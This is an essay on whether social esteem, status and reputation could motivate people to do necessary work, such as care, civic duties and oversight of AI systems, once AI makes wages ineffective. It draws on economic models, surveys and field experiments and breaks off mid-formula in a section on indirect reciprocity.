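# Social Status and Reputation as Incentives When AI Does Most Necessary Work

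## What would still need human effort, and why pay might not supply it

Social status and reputation act as incentives when people make sacrifices because of what others will think of them. Esteem is others' good opinion of a person, and disesteem is their bad opinion. Status is a person's rank in a group. Reputation is what people believe about someone based on past conduct, including conduct they did not see. In most economies today, these motives exist alongside wages, but wages are the main reason people turn up for work. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most necessary work, wages may lose that role, and esteem, shame and reputation are the obvious replacements.

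This is a problem only if some tasks still need people and pay no longer attracts people to them, and neither condition is certain.

### How pay could lose its force

A state could guarantee everyone enough income for food and rent, whether or not they work. Wages would still add to that income, but nobody would need them to get by, so employers would have to pay much more for unpleasant work.

Wages could also become so small compared with whatever else people receive that earning them makes little difference. Someone who gets 100,000 a year as a share of what machines produce, and could earn another 500 by working, has little reason to bother.

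Or goods could become so cheap that even people offered a high wage would have nothing left they wanted to buy with it.

Pay might fail to attract workers for three reasons, which people often confuse but which call for different remedies. If people have a guaranteed income, a high enough wage can still attract them, provided someone will fund it. If wages are low because machines do the same job for less, no private employer has a reason to raise them. If people already have everything they want to buy, higher wages won't attract them.

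Economists have worked out the low-wage case in some detail. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI reaches the point where enough computing power ("compute") can do any job a person can, and that the stock of compute then keeps growing without limit. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ α)

where α is the compute it takes to replicate what one person does in a unit of time. For some jobs α may be enormous. Restrepo's reply to the thought that a machine could never replace a good therapist is that enough compute would make up for the missing human touch, so the model treats therapy as a job with a high α.

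Restrepo then splits work into two kinds. Output cannot rise indefinitely unless the amount of bottleneck work, or its price, also rises indefinitely. Likely examples are producing energy, advancing science and policing. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount and a bounded price while everything else grows. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and judicial work as examples. Restrepo's July 2025 draft, which called this "accessory work", also listed religious and civic organisations and the preservation of nature.

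In this model machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because otherwise a fixed number of humans would hold back a growing economy. A worker's wage then equals the value of the compute that he or she saves. If one unit of compute adds A to output, and a person's most compute-intensive task takes α units to replicate, that person's wage is A × α. People in supplementary work that is not automated earn less than this, since at a higher wage it would be cheaper to automate their work. Wages are therefore capped while output keeps growing, so labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^54 for all the computers the economy might one day run. Ten billion brains at the upper figure come to 10^28, or one part in 10^26 of that total. Restrepo writes that "we would not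 be missed" if half of humanity stopped working in such a world.

Total wages in the model are still at least as high as they were before AI, so it does not predict poverty. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they did before it existed. If they produced more there than they had earned outside, moving them would raise total output, and a competitive economy would already have moved them. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident in *Discussion*, a reply to the chapter. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none, while today's workers start from partial automation. They add that rare minerals, space and energy could run short in ways the model leaves out. Restrepo concedes part of this, acknowledging that the argument fails if the zone without AI has to compete for other scarce resources.

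This model also doesn't show that pay will stop motivating people. Someone with no capital or state support will work hard for whatever the market offers, so low wages would remove the incentive to work only if people also had a guaranteed income or widely shared ownership of the machines. Pay can even become a stronger incentive for some people before the economy reaches Restrepo's end state. If automation is held back by invention rather than a shortage of compute, people doing the last tasks that machines cannot yet do earn large premiums until machines can do those tasks too.

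### Will money matter more instead?

Many people expect money to matter more after full automation. However rich the economy gets, it stays finite, and somebody has to decide who gets limited goods such as land by the sea. Positional goods will also stay scarce because their value depends on having more of them than others have, and no amount of production can give everyone the best house in town. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think that full automation will probably bring ever-increasing inequality. Until now capital and labour have needed each other. In the paper's example, hammers lose value when there are not enough hands to use them. This has limited how far owners could pull ahead, but full automation removes the need for workers.

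I think this objection is right about money and mostly beside the point about wages.

Someone who owns a data centre can outbid anyone whose wage is capped at the cost of equivalent compute, so working harder will not get that worker a house by the sea. A job can therefore be worth hardly anything to the person doing it, even when capital is worth more than ever.

The exception is work that buyers want because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle and achievement are the point, and it is hard to say how much compute would replace an athlete. The economist Alex Imas makes a related argument about goods that people value because a human made them. Rich owners might pay well for such things, which a buyer can have for himself or herself, but much of what would still need people is not like that.

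### Tasks that would still need people

Any list of tasks that would still need people is partly a guess. Care of the sick and old probably belongs on it, since many patients may still want a person for company even if machines do the lifting and monitoring. So does raising children. People may want other people to sit on juries and hold civic office even when a machine would decide as well. People would also have to oversee the AI systems, because if other AI systems did all the overseeing, those would need oversight too. Shared places need people who notice problems and care enough to act, even if machines do the sweeping. People would also still need to refrain from harming others, which no machine can do for them.

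Restrepo's categories fit this list awkwardly because people may need a task done to live well even if the economy can grow without it. Judicial work may be supplementary, in that output could keep growing while the number of trials stayed the same, but most people would care if the courts closed.

Several of these tasks produce public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide them. Suppose ten neighbours depend on an AI system that runs their water supply, and someone has to spend an evening checking its decisions. The work is a burden of 6 units to whoever does it, and the safer supply is worth 1 unit to each of the ten. The total benefit of 10 exceeds the burden, but the person who does the checking ends up 5 units worse off because they receive only 1 unit of that benefit.

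If all ten neighbours take an evening, each ends up with 10 − 6 = 4. If nine do and one stays at home, the one at home gets 9 and the others get 3 each. Staying at home is the better choice whatever the others do, so if each neighbour considers only their own gain, nobody checks anything and everybody gets 0. Free riding means benefiting from a shared effort without contributing to it.

The standard remedy is to tax the ten neighbours and hire an inspector. This works as long as a wage attracts an inspector, which is in doubt. But the reward does not have to be money. Anything worth more than 5 to whoever does the checking will change the result, and the good opinion of the other nine neighbours might be worth that much.

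### What people say they would do

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India about what they value in their jobs and what it would take for them to leave. The polling organisation More in Common ran the survey in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works.

Jacobs sorted respondents by which group of work features they rated most important. "Transactional" workers put pay and benefits first, "intrinsic" workers put purpose, learning or contribution to society first, "community" workers put belonging and company first, and "status-driven" workers put social status or recognition from others first. These groups cover 6,224 people and exclude those without jobs and those whose answers showed no clear priority.

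Jacobs then offered workers a guaranteed income if they quit, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in ten-point steps to 120%. Another question asked how they would spend their time if they lost their job and had a basic income to live on. They could choose several activities.

| Profile | Share of classified workers | Median offer needed to quit | Refused even 120% | Would volunteer or give care | Would seek paid work or start a business |
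|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | 90% of salary | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Transactional | 26% | 80% | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status-driven | 17% | 70% | 17% | 45% | 55% |

The medians here include people who refused every offer. Excluding those people lowers each median by ten points. Among transactional workers, 79% would turn to leisure such as rest, hobbies or travel.

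The status-driven group matters most here, and its answers are not very encouraging. These workers would leave their jobs for the least money, and they are no more likely than transactional workers to volunteer or look after someone. Jacobs suggests that they would live on the income while looking for something more prestigious. That explains only part of it, because once Jacobs adjusts for age, income and other factors, the three non-transactional groups are about equally likely to go on to paid work or a business. Status-driven workers also feel surer of finding another job. People who want status seem likely to pursue it where it is now found, in jobs and companies. The survey doesn't show whether they would take up care work or inspection if those carried more prestige.

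The 17% figure also needs care because it rests on a single question. It averages about 10% in Britain and the United States with 22% in Denmark and 27% in India, where the online sample was mostly urban graduates. It also counts only people for whom status ranked highest. More than a quarter of workers rated status "very important", but many of them rated something else just as highly.

About 75% of workers said they would quit for an income equal to their full salary, although 81% of respondents were satisfied with their jobs. Roughly a quarter said they would keep working, even though they would earn no more than if they quit. Some may be counting on a future raise, but Jacobs doubts that this explains much, since the youngest workers, with the most raises ahead of them, accepted the lowest offers.

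Answers like these are good for comparing groups who faced the same question, but much weaker as forecasts. Respondents lost nothing by saying no to an imaginary income, and none of them actually left a job. People may not know how they would feel after a year at home, or in a town where most of their neighbours had also stopped working. Jacobs also warns that the profiles may result from the jobs people have. For example, someone in a dull job may put pay first because there is little else in it to value.

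### What people do when they need not work

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, looks at people who already live without needing a wage, or without a job. In the American and Swedish studies of lottery winners it cites, 85% to 89% of winners kept working, which seems at first to contradict the survey. The average prize ran from just under $400,000 in Sweden to $7.2 million in one American study, where even the winners who stayed at work had won $5.2 million on average. But many of the Swedish winners took unpaid leave or cut their hours.

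Part of the difference is surely that people misjudge what they would do, but the two groups also faced different choices. A lottery winner who keeps working has both the prize and the salary, while Jacobs's respondents had to give up one to get the other. The lottery studies show that people will go on working for a wage they hardly need, but not whether they would work for no wage or who would take the unpleasant jobs. Winners with psychologically rewarding work were the most likely to keep working.

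Retirees give better evidence about esteem. In large American surveys, over 90% are satisfied with their lives, though the 20% to 30% who feel they had no choice about retiring fare worse. The most informative cases are people who were unemployed when they reached retirement age. In a German study, their life satisfaction rose significantly. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. Chan and colleagues interpret this as the lifting of a penalty on able-bodied people without work. If so, the rise measures how much disesteem hurts. Volunteering for about an hour a week is also enough to improve older people's wellbeing, and it helps more when they feel appreciated.

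The review studied how people feel, not whether necessary tasks get done, and the Gulf states give reason to worry about the tasks. In 2001 most of these states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier than private ones, perhaps largely because of better pay and lighter workloads. But many young citizens preferred to stay unemployed and wait for a government post rather than take a private job, so a comfortable guarantee made other work harder to fill. The guarantee also left people dependent on whoever provided it. When governments cut subsidies after oil prices collapsed in the 2010s and the public objected, the authorities often responded with repression.

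Esteem could also make people dependent, if they cannot do without the approval of those who judge them. The two questions are therefore whether the wish for esteem leads people to make sacrifices for others reliably enough to fill the gaps that wages would leave, and whether it can do so without coercion, so that anyone who would rather not take part can really refuse.

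## How the wish for esteem can make people contribute

Someone might spend an evening checking the AI system that runs their shared water supply to earn the good opinion of nine neighbours. But somebody has to notice who did the checking, thank them, and have an awkward talk with anyone who never takes a turn. Each of these tasks takes a little effort and benefits the whole group, so every neighbour would rather leave it to the others. Free riding would therefore prevent the praise for the same reason it prevented the checking.

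Many social theorists have drawn this conclusion about norms in general. They argue that if people won't keep the streets clean because each would rather somebody else did it, they won't take the trouble to enforce a norm against litter either. Brennan and Pettit (2000), in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, call this a pseudo-problem.

### Why being seen can be enough

Brennan, an economist, and Pettit, a philosopher, start from three assumptions. People care what others think of them even when the others say nothing. Everyone can often tell that somebody has seen an act and formed an opinion of it, or at least might have. What people do affects how much esteem they can expect. If all this holds, people reward and punish one another just by being there. A neighbour who passes the pump house on her way home and sees who is inside has already given a reward. This took no extra effort, because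 she was not there to check and could not help forming an opinion.

Frank and Pettit (2018), in *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem*, cite a study of women in New York's public washrooms that suggests another person's presence can be enough to make people act on their wish for esteem. About 35% washed their hands when nobody else was there, and nearly 80% did when somebody was.

This answers the puzzle only for conduct that people see in their ordinary day and judge by a shared standard. Passers-by don't see someone sitting up at night with a confused parent. Finding out what happened and telling others both take effort, so enforcement is again a burden for some of the care that would still need people. The argument also covers only the opinions people form of each other, because openly shaming or excluding someone does burden whoever does it.

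### Why esteem is scarce and nobody can hand it out

Brennan and Pettit argue that esteem is scarce in the sense that it gets harder to earn as more people try to earn it, because people judge one another largely by comparison. A dog owner who doesn't clean up after the dog attracts far more disesteem in a town where nearly every owner does than in one where most leave the mess. If nobody else picks up the litter beyond their own fence, a householder who does earns esteem that would mostly disappear if everyone did the same. Frank and Pettit compare monks with politicians. A monk earns very little esteem for honesty and is disgraced by a lie, whereas an honest politician wins praise and a dishonest one may lose hardly any esteem.

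As esteem draws more people into a task, their motive gradually shifts from winning esteem by doing it to avoiding disesteem for not doing it. Brennan and Pettit count avoiding disesteem as a form of esteem, so by their definition esteem is still the incentive. But the difference between a reward and a penalty matters a good deal to anyone worried about coercion.

Esteem also differs from money in that nobody can decide to give it, because an opinion is an involuntary response to how someone appears. A person who offers to admire a nurse in return for a month of night shifts is offering only kind words, and both of them know it. The nurse also cannot pass some of the esteem she enjoys on to a friend, as she could with cash.

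People can choose to help someone win esteem. They can pay attention to the person's work, speak well of it to others, or associate with the person in public, as a Nobel laureate does by taking on a collaborator. Even this help loses its force when it is openly traded, because a bought recommendation is poor evidence of what the recommender thinks. Brennan and Pettit believe that most of the trade is unplanned. People give attention and praise to those they sincerely admire, but they tend to drift away from those who never return it.

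An authority that wanted to reward people with esteem could control only the outward signs of it, such as a medal or a name in print. It could not make anyone think better of the people it honored.

### Can people win esteem by trying to?

The social theorist Jon Elster, quoted by Brennan and Pettit, raised a more basic difficulty: "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". If a volunteer visits the sick to look kind, and everybody can tell, the visits are no longer evidence of kindness. If esteem stops working as an incentive once people notice that others are seeking it, it would be a weak replacement for wages.

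Brennan and Pettit reply that the difficulty applies much more to character than to ability. A pianist who is obviously showing off still plays well, and listeners may find her vain but still admire her playing. They add that people don't regard the wish for esteem as purely bad, since someone who cared nothing for anyone's opinion would seem shameless. People also often give a vain person credit for doing the right thing. Oskar Schindler may have worked so hard to save his Jewish workers because he could not bear for them to think badly of him, but most people would still rank him far above a less vain man who did nothing.

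Brennan and Pettit's most important reply is that people can want esteem without aiming at it. A researcher may work for years out of habit and interest, hardly thinking about her standing, but she might slacken or move to another field if the recognition stopped. Her wish for esteem changes what she does only when she gets too little of it. Brennan and Pettit call this the virtual pursuit of esteem. Observers have no reason to think less of her for it, because she ordinarily does the work for its own sake.

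Frank and Pettit later added that observers tend to explain what people do by their character, even when the situation explains it just as well, so they usually take honest behaviour as a sign of honesty. Someone who acts well for appearances' sake may also come to act well by habit, as Aristotle thought. Frank and Pettit admit that how often this happens is an empirical question, and they have no figures for it.

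The replies work better for some tasks than for others. If someone inspects an AI system to show off, her motive doesn't matter as long as she finds the faults. Caring for the sick, raising children and sitting on a jury are harder cases, because people want whoever does them to have the right motives as well as the right skills.

### A model of who contributes

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, turn the wish for esteem into a formula that can sit beside pay. Each person either contributes to some shared task or doesn't. In its simplest form, a person contributes if

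v + y − c + μ(honour − stigma) ≥ 0

Here v is how much a person wants to contribute for its own sake, y is the pay and c is the burden of the task. Nobody can see anyone else's v, so people guess it from what others do. Honour is the average v of those who contribute, and stigma is the average v of those who don't, so a lower stigma value means a worse reputation for not contributing. The reputational weight μ is how much a person gains or loses from what others conclude about them.

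Suppose that v is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. Everyone above some threshold v* contributes and everyone below it stays at home. The average v of the contributors is then (1 + v*)/2, and that of the others is v*/2. The difference is always 1/2, so the person who is just undecided has

v* = c − y − μ/2

and the share of people who contribute is 1 − v*. The table below starts with a task that carries some pay and some esteem, then removes the pay.

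| Situation | Burden c | Pay y | Reputational weight μ | Threshold v* | Share contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and esteem together | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Pay disappears | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Reputation weighs more | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| The task gets lighter | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Some of each | 0.65 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% |

A community that loses pay as an incentive can therefore get its contributors back by making reputation matter two and a half times as much, cutting the burden of the task by more than a third, or doing some of both. With neither pay nor esteem, only 20% would contribute.

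When 70% of people contribute, their average v is 0.65, which is 0.15 above the average for everyone. The 30% who stay at home have an average v of 0.15, which is 0.35 below it. With μ at 1.0, a contributor gains 0.15 in reputation and a person who stays at home loses 0.35, so most of the pressure falls on those who stay at home. Reputation is a positional good in this model because the contributors' total gain equals the others' total loss.

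Nobody has to fund esteem, but in the same figures everyone is worse off in the row with heavier reputational weight than in the row with pay. Contributors lose 0.3 in pay and gain 0.09 in reputation, so each is 0.21 worse off. Those who stay at home also lose 0.21, all of it in reputation. The saving on wages is 0.3 for each of the 70% who contribute, or 0.21 per head, so the heavier reputational pressure has the same effect as a tax of 0.21 on everyone. Making the task lighter instead also removes the wage bill and leaves everybody exactly as well off as they were with pay, though somebody may have to pay for the machines that make it lighter.

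Competition for reputation may make people worse off on balance. Bénabou and Tirole cite a field experiment by Butera and colleagues (2022) in which each further gain in image was worth less than the one before. If that holds generally, those who lose reputation lose more than the others gain.

### When almost everyone contributes, or almost no one

The gap between honour and stigma stayed at 1/2 only because v was spread evenly. More plausibly, most people are moderately willing to help, and few are very willing or very unwilling. Bénabou and Tirole prove that the gap is then widest when almost everyone or almost no one contributes, and narrowest somewhere in between.

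If nearly everyone contributes, those who don't must be unusually selfish, so the stigma is severe. This is why few people openly mistreat their children. If hardly anyone contributes, those who do must be unusually generous, and they win great honour, like someone who gives a kidney to a stranger. When about half contribute, observers can infer little about anyone from their choice. Suppose the distribution of v is a symmetrical triangle between 0 and 1, with its peak at 1/2. The gap between the average v of contributors and that of non-contributors is close to 1/2 at either extreme, but only 1/3 when half the population contributes. The reputational weight must then be about 50% larger to produce the same pressure as at the extremes.

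Esteem therefore motivates people least when only about half of them do a task, and participation may well be near that level in a community that loses pay. Once participation is high, each new contributor puts more pressure on the rest to join, so the norm reinforces itself. If reputation matters enough, the same community can be stable at either a high or a low rate of contribution.

Norms of this kind can also take a long time to repair. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023) on local taxes in Britain, which 97% of people used to pay. Between 1990 and 1993 the government replaced the old property-based tax with a deeply unpopular poll tax, and evasion rose to about 15%. After the government went back to taxing property, evasion fell slowly and in 2009 was still above its level before the poll tax. If people stopped turning up for a shared duty during a few years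 of upheaval, restoring the old arrangements might not be enough to get them to return.

### How pay can spoil esteem

So far we have assumed that pay and esteem add up, but sometimes a payment makes people less willing to contribute. Economists call this crowding out, and penalties can cause it too. When some day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late.

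Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, explain crowding out by what observers can infer. People differ in how much they care about the cause and in how much they care about money. If there is no payment, someone who gives blood evidently cares about the cause. If the blood bank pays, the donor may just want the money, so giving blood earns less esteem. When the two traits are unrelated, the weight that observers give to a person's contribution as evidence of good motives is

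1 ÷ (1 + y²θ²)

where y is again the pay, and θ measures how widely people vary in their love of money compared with how widely they vary in their care for the cause. With θ = 1, the weight is 1 without pay, 1/2 when y is 1 and 1/5 when y is 2. If people care enough about their reputations, this loss outweighs the money over some range of payments, and contributions fall. A large enough payment still brings in more people than no payment at all.

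Bénabou and Tirole see a striking match between their theory and an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people in Sweden to join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the $7 to a cancer charity. Among men, the figures were 28%, 37% and 33%, and the rise with payment was not statistically significant. The match depends on assuming that women care more than men about looking compassionate. The groups were also small, averaging about 40 people each.

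This is mildly good news for a world without effective wages. A task that people once did for pay might start to earn real esteem once the pay stops, because everyone can see that those who still do it aren't doing it for money. The worked example leaves this effect out, so its fall from 70% to 40% may be too steep.

Publicity has a similar weakness. People also differ in how much they care about their image, so when a community makes good deeds more visible, observers begin to suspect that people are doing them for show, which is Elster's point again. A community that tried to raise μ in the table from 0.4 to 1.0 by publicity alone would therefore find each increase less effective than it had hoped.

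Making a task easier can also backfire if it hides who is doing it. Bénabou and Tirole cite Patricia Funk's study of Switzerland, where postal voting made it easier to vote but prevented people from seeing who had gone to the polls. Turnout did not rise overall, and in small communes it fell.

### What happened when researchers made contributions visible

Field experiments give some idea of how strong these effects are in practice. All the experiments described here took place in economies where people still worked for pay. Those in Zambia and Sierra Leone ran for a year or longer, but none of the experiments tested whether esteem could get someone to do a hard job for years.

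Yoeli, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted to prevent blackouts. Residents could volunteer for a device that turned down their air conditioning when demand was dangerously high. Everyone on the grid benefits from this, but only the volunteers' homes get warmer. The researchers posted sign-up sheets near the mailboxes for 3 to 10 days. Some sheets asked for a name and flat number, and others only for a code that neighbours could not recognise. Among 1,408 residents, 3.0% signed up when the sheet asked for a code and 8.8% when it asked for a name.

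The company usually offered $25, which raised sign-ups by only about 0.9 percentage points. One version of the paper gives the advantage of names over money as "over four times" and another gives it as "nearly seven times", so the percentages are a safer guide than the ratio. The $25 payment was also very small. Yoeli and colleagues estimate that $174 would have worked as well as the names, assuming that sign-ups would rise in proportion to the money.

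The effect was strongest where people had lasting relationships with their neighbours. Sign-ups rose from 2.4% to 9.9% among homeowners, but only from 4.5% to 5.9% among renters. In blocks of flats, where neighbours meet more often, they rose from 4.8% to 11.4%, compared with 2.4% to 3.8% in houses. Homeowners and renters differ in many other ways, though adjusting for some of these made the result stronger. A person who can easily move away has less to fear from the neighbours' opinion, which protects renters from social pressure but also weakens their incentive to contribute.

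Another part of the experiment is less convincing. The researchers sent 1,005 other residents the same offer without mentioning the public benefit. They expected names to matter less here, since nobody earns esteem for accepting a new feature from the electricity company. The gap did shrink, with 6.1% signing up under a code and 8.6% under their names. But it shrank because twice as many people signed up anonymously as before, while almost as many signed their names. A theory about reputation doesn't obviously explain that. With either letter, more than nine in ten people declined even when their neighbours could see who had signed.

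*No margin, no mission?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack, 2014) reports an experiment in Lusaka, Zambia, where a public health organisation trained hairdressers and barbers to talk to customers about HIV and sell them female condoms. The researchers divided the city into 205 areas and randomly assigned each area to one of four schemes. The first group got no reward. The second kept 10% of the price of each pack, and the third kept 90%. The fourth got a poster of a thermometer to hang in the salon, with a star for each pack sold, and anyone in that group who sold more than 216 packs in the year would receive a certificate at a ceremony.

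Over the year, the 771 people who came to the training bought an average of 9 further packs to sell. Those with stars bought over twice as many as those without a reward, a difference of 7.66 packs, and the effect did not wear off. Neither payment made a significant difference overall. To test whether the poster was simply working as advertising, the researchers gave some of the other salons an identical-looking thermometer that showed average sales in the area, and it had no effect. Stars also worked better where more salons nearby had them, as one would expect if the stylists cared about how they compared with their neighbours.

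The payments were too small for a fair comparison between honour and money, however. Even the higher one was 450 kwacha a pack, when a haircut cost 3,000, and few customers wanted the product. Money did raise sales among the poorest stylists, to whom 450 kwacha meant more. The stars doubled sales, but from a very low level, as more than half of all the stylists bought no further packs all year. Pay did not undermine the stylists' motives either. The researchers had measured each stylist's commitment by asking how much of a small sum they would give to an HIV charity. J-PAL's *The Role of Incentives in the Distribution of Public Goods in Zambia*, a summary by a research network that runs field trials, reports that the more committed stylists responded more strongly to both the high payment and the stars.

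The most ambitious of these experiments ran for 26 months at 120 clinics in Sierra Leone, where children need five vaccinations in their first year. Karing (2024), in *Social Signaling and Childhood Immunization*, gave parents a way to show others that they had kept to the schedule. In one group of clinics, children received a yellow bracelet at the first vaccination and exchanged it for a green one after having all five on time. In a second group, the exchange came after four vaccinations. In a third, parents could choose either colour, so the colour did not indicate which vaccinations a child had received. A fourth group had no bracelets. Karing collected data on 4,897 children.

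In the clinics without bracelets, 57% of children had all five vaccinations on time. The green bracelet for the fifth vaccination raised this by 13.3 percentage points, and by 10.5 points compared with bracelets that revealed nothing. Parents began keeping to the schedule months before they could earn the green bracelet. By age one, 78% of children in the green bracelet group had all five vaccinations, on time or late, against 69% without bracelets. At age two the difference was about 5 points, which could have been due to chance.

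The bracelet for four vaccinations had almost no effect. This does not fit a simple reading of the model, in which failing to do what most people do carries a stigma, because 74% of parents already completed four on time. Karing suggests that other parents could not interpret the yellow bracelet, because they had to know a child's age and when each vaccination was due to tell whether the child was late. A green bracelet was clear to everyone. Parents may also have thought the fifth vaccination more important. If the first explanation is right, stigma is harder to produce than honour, since onlookers often cannot tell a refusal from bad luck or lack of opportunity. A system that records everyone's circumstances would remove this uncertainty, which protects people from stigma.

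The Sierra Leone result is strong evidence that people will go to some trouble, well in advance, for a visible sign of good conduct. But these people were parents taking their own children to a clinic. Although this protects the neighbours too, a parent probably has a stronger reason to go than someone whose turn it is to sit with a stranger.

In *Getting More Work for Nothing?*, Kosfeld and Neckermann (2011) hired students for a database project with an international non-governmental organisation and promised some of them a congratulatory card for the best performance. The card had no material value, but the offer raised performance by about 12% on average. The students had already taken the job, so the result concerns how hard people work and leaves open whether recognition would attract them to a job. The card also created a small contest for rank, because only the best performer could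 win it.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognition helps most where people already care about the work. In Zambia, the stars had a larger effect on stylists who were committed to the cause. But Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) varied how meaningful a job seemed to the people doing it and found that recognition added less when the job seemed more meaningful, while money worked equally well either way. They suggest that meaning and recognition may satisfy the same need. If so, praise would add least to care and civic work, which many people already find meaningful.

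Recognition may also lose its effect when it is repeated. *Awards at Work* (Neckermann, Cueni and Frey, 2012) found that employees who won awards then did better in parts of the job that the awards did not cover, and that the improvement was much larger after a first award than after later ones. The stars in Zambia remained effective for a year, but they gave customers and colleagues a running count of sales, whereas a repeat award mostly confirms what everyone already believes about the winner.

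## How reputations form and spread

Much of the work that would still need people happens out of sight. A man who sits up all night with his confused father can gain a reputation for it only if someone finds out and tells others.

A reputation forms when someone observes an act or its results, judges it, and passes the judgement on. People who saw nothing then treat the person who acted accordingly. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, suggests that praise and blame matter to people mainly because they often lead to something more material. Brennan and Pettit, by contrast, assume that people want esteem for its own sake. The models below count only material consequences, so they may understate how strongly a good reputation motivates people.

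### Helping those who have helped others

In 1998 the mathematician Karl Sigmund and the biologist Martin Nowak published a simple model of how people can gain from a reputation for helping. Strangers meet in pairs, from a population so large that no two meet again. In each pair, chance decides who can help and who would receive the help. A person who helps loses c and the recipient gains b, which is larger than c. The recipient can never return the favour, but someone else who hears about it may help the helper. Helping people because they are known to have helped others is called indirect reciprocity.

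Suppose everyone follows the rule "help, unless you know that this person refused to help last time". The chance of knowing the other person's record is q, and people whose record is unknown get the benefit of the doubt. Over one turn as helper and one as recipient, someone who follows the rule ends up with b − c. Someone who always refuses carries no burden and still gets help from anyone who doesn't know their record, which comes to (1 − q)b on average. Following the rule is the better choice if

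b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b

Suppose a night at a sickbed is a burden of 6 to the helper and a benefit of 10 to the patient. Helping then leaves a person better off than refusing only if people know more than 60% of one another's records. If they know 70%, a helper ends up with 4 and a refuser with 3. If they know only half, the refuser ends up with 5, which is more than the helper's 4.

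However, good information is not enough to get people to start helping. If q is 0.7 and everyone else always refuses, one person who follows the rule will help the 30% whose records she doesn't know, lose 1.8 on average and get nothing back. As in Bénabou and Tirole's model, the same community can be stable with a lot of helping or with none.

Capable machines would weaken this incentive, because the only penalty in the model is that other people refuse to help. If a machine could give the patient 3 of those 10 units, the patient would lose only 7 from a refusal, and q would have to exceed 6/7, or about 86%. A bad reputation would then have to deprive people of something that machines can't supply, such as company or a place in a group they want to join.

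### Why simple scoring punishes the wrong people

The rule can punish people for upholding it. For example, Ann has always helped others, but today she rightly refuses to help Bob, a known cheat. Carol hears only that Ann refused someone, so she refuses to help Ann. Ann can recover her reputation by helping the next person, but in the meantime she has lost Carol's help. Sigmund reports that cooperation can last for a while under this kind of scoring, but chance disturbances eventually cause everyone in the model population to stop helping.

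As a remedy, the economist Robert Sugden had already proposed counting a refusal against someone only if the person they refused was in good standing. The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa then searched for every rule that would work. An observer can consider whether the potential helper was good or bad beforehand, whether the recipient was good or bad, and whether the potential helper helped, which makes eight possible situations. A rule assigns the potential helper a good or bad reputation in each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found that only eight could keep a population cooperating and leave no advantage to a minority who behaved differently.

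Under all of these "leading eight" rules, helping a good person earns a good reputation and refusing to help one earns a bad reputation. A good person can also refuse to help a bad one and keep their good reputation. The rules differ on the three remaining situations: a good person helps a bad one, a bad person helps a bad one, and a bad person refuses to help a bad one. Each can be judged good or bad, which gives 2^3 = 8 rules. The table compares simple scoring with the two simplest of the eight.

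| What the person did | Simple scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped someone good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused someone good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped someone bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused someone bad | Bad | Good | Good |

Ann keeps her good name under either of the repaired rules, but Carol now has to know about Bob as well as Ann. Whether Bob deserved his bad name may depend on whom he refused. Sigmund notes that many people in experiments seem to judge by the act alone, possibly because considering more takes too much thought. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani) used everyday scenarios to find out which rules people apply. People did not clearly approve or disapprove of refusing help to someone who deserved to be refused.

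### When people disagree about who is good

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation, as if one person saw each act and the whole population accepted that person's verdict. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) removed this assumption. In its main simulations, each of 50 people kept a private list of who was good and saw 90% of what the others did, but misread 5% of what they saw. The person helped gained five times what the helper gave up. People could follow one of the leading eight rules, always help or always refuse, and they tended to copy whoever was doing best.

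A single mistake about someone's reputation can spread far. Suppose Ann wrongly believes that Bob is a cheat and refuses to help him. Carol, who knows Bob is honest, sees the refusal and starts to think badly of Ann. Dan, who also wrongly believes Bob is a cheat, approves of what Ann did. Carol and Dan now disagree about Ann, and they will then disagree about anyone who helps or refuses her.

Under stern judging, the simulated opinions eventually became random, so a good reputation was no evidence of good conduct. Simple standing failed because people who always refused to help also refused one another, which the rule permits, so about 31% of them had good reputations. Five of the eight rules sustained hardly any cooperation. The most successful was "consistent standing", under which exactly one action is right in each situation. For example, a good person must refuse to help a bad one, but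 a bad person can regain a good reputation by helping another bad person. The population followed this rule 89% of the time, but even when it was common, the rate of helping rarely exceeded 65%.

Sigmund gives a rough calculation of how much the choice of rule matters. It treats people's opinions as independent, which is nearly true if each person sees only a few acts. If a fraction ε of intended help goes wrong, and everyone uses simple standing, the share of favourable opinions settles at

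1 ÷ (1 + √ε)

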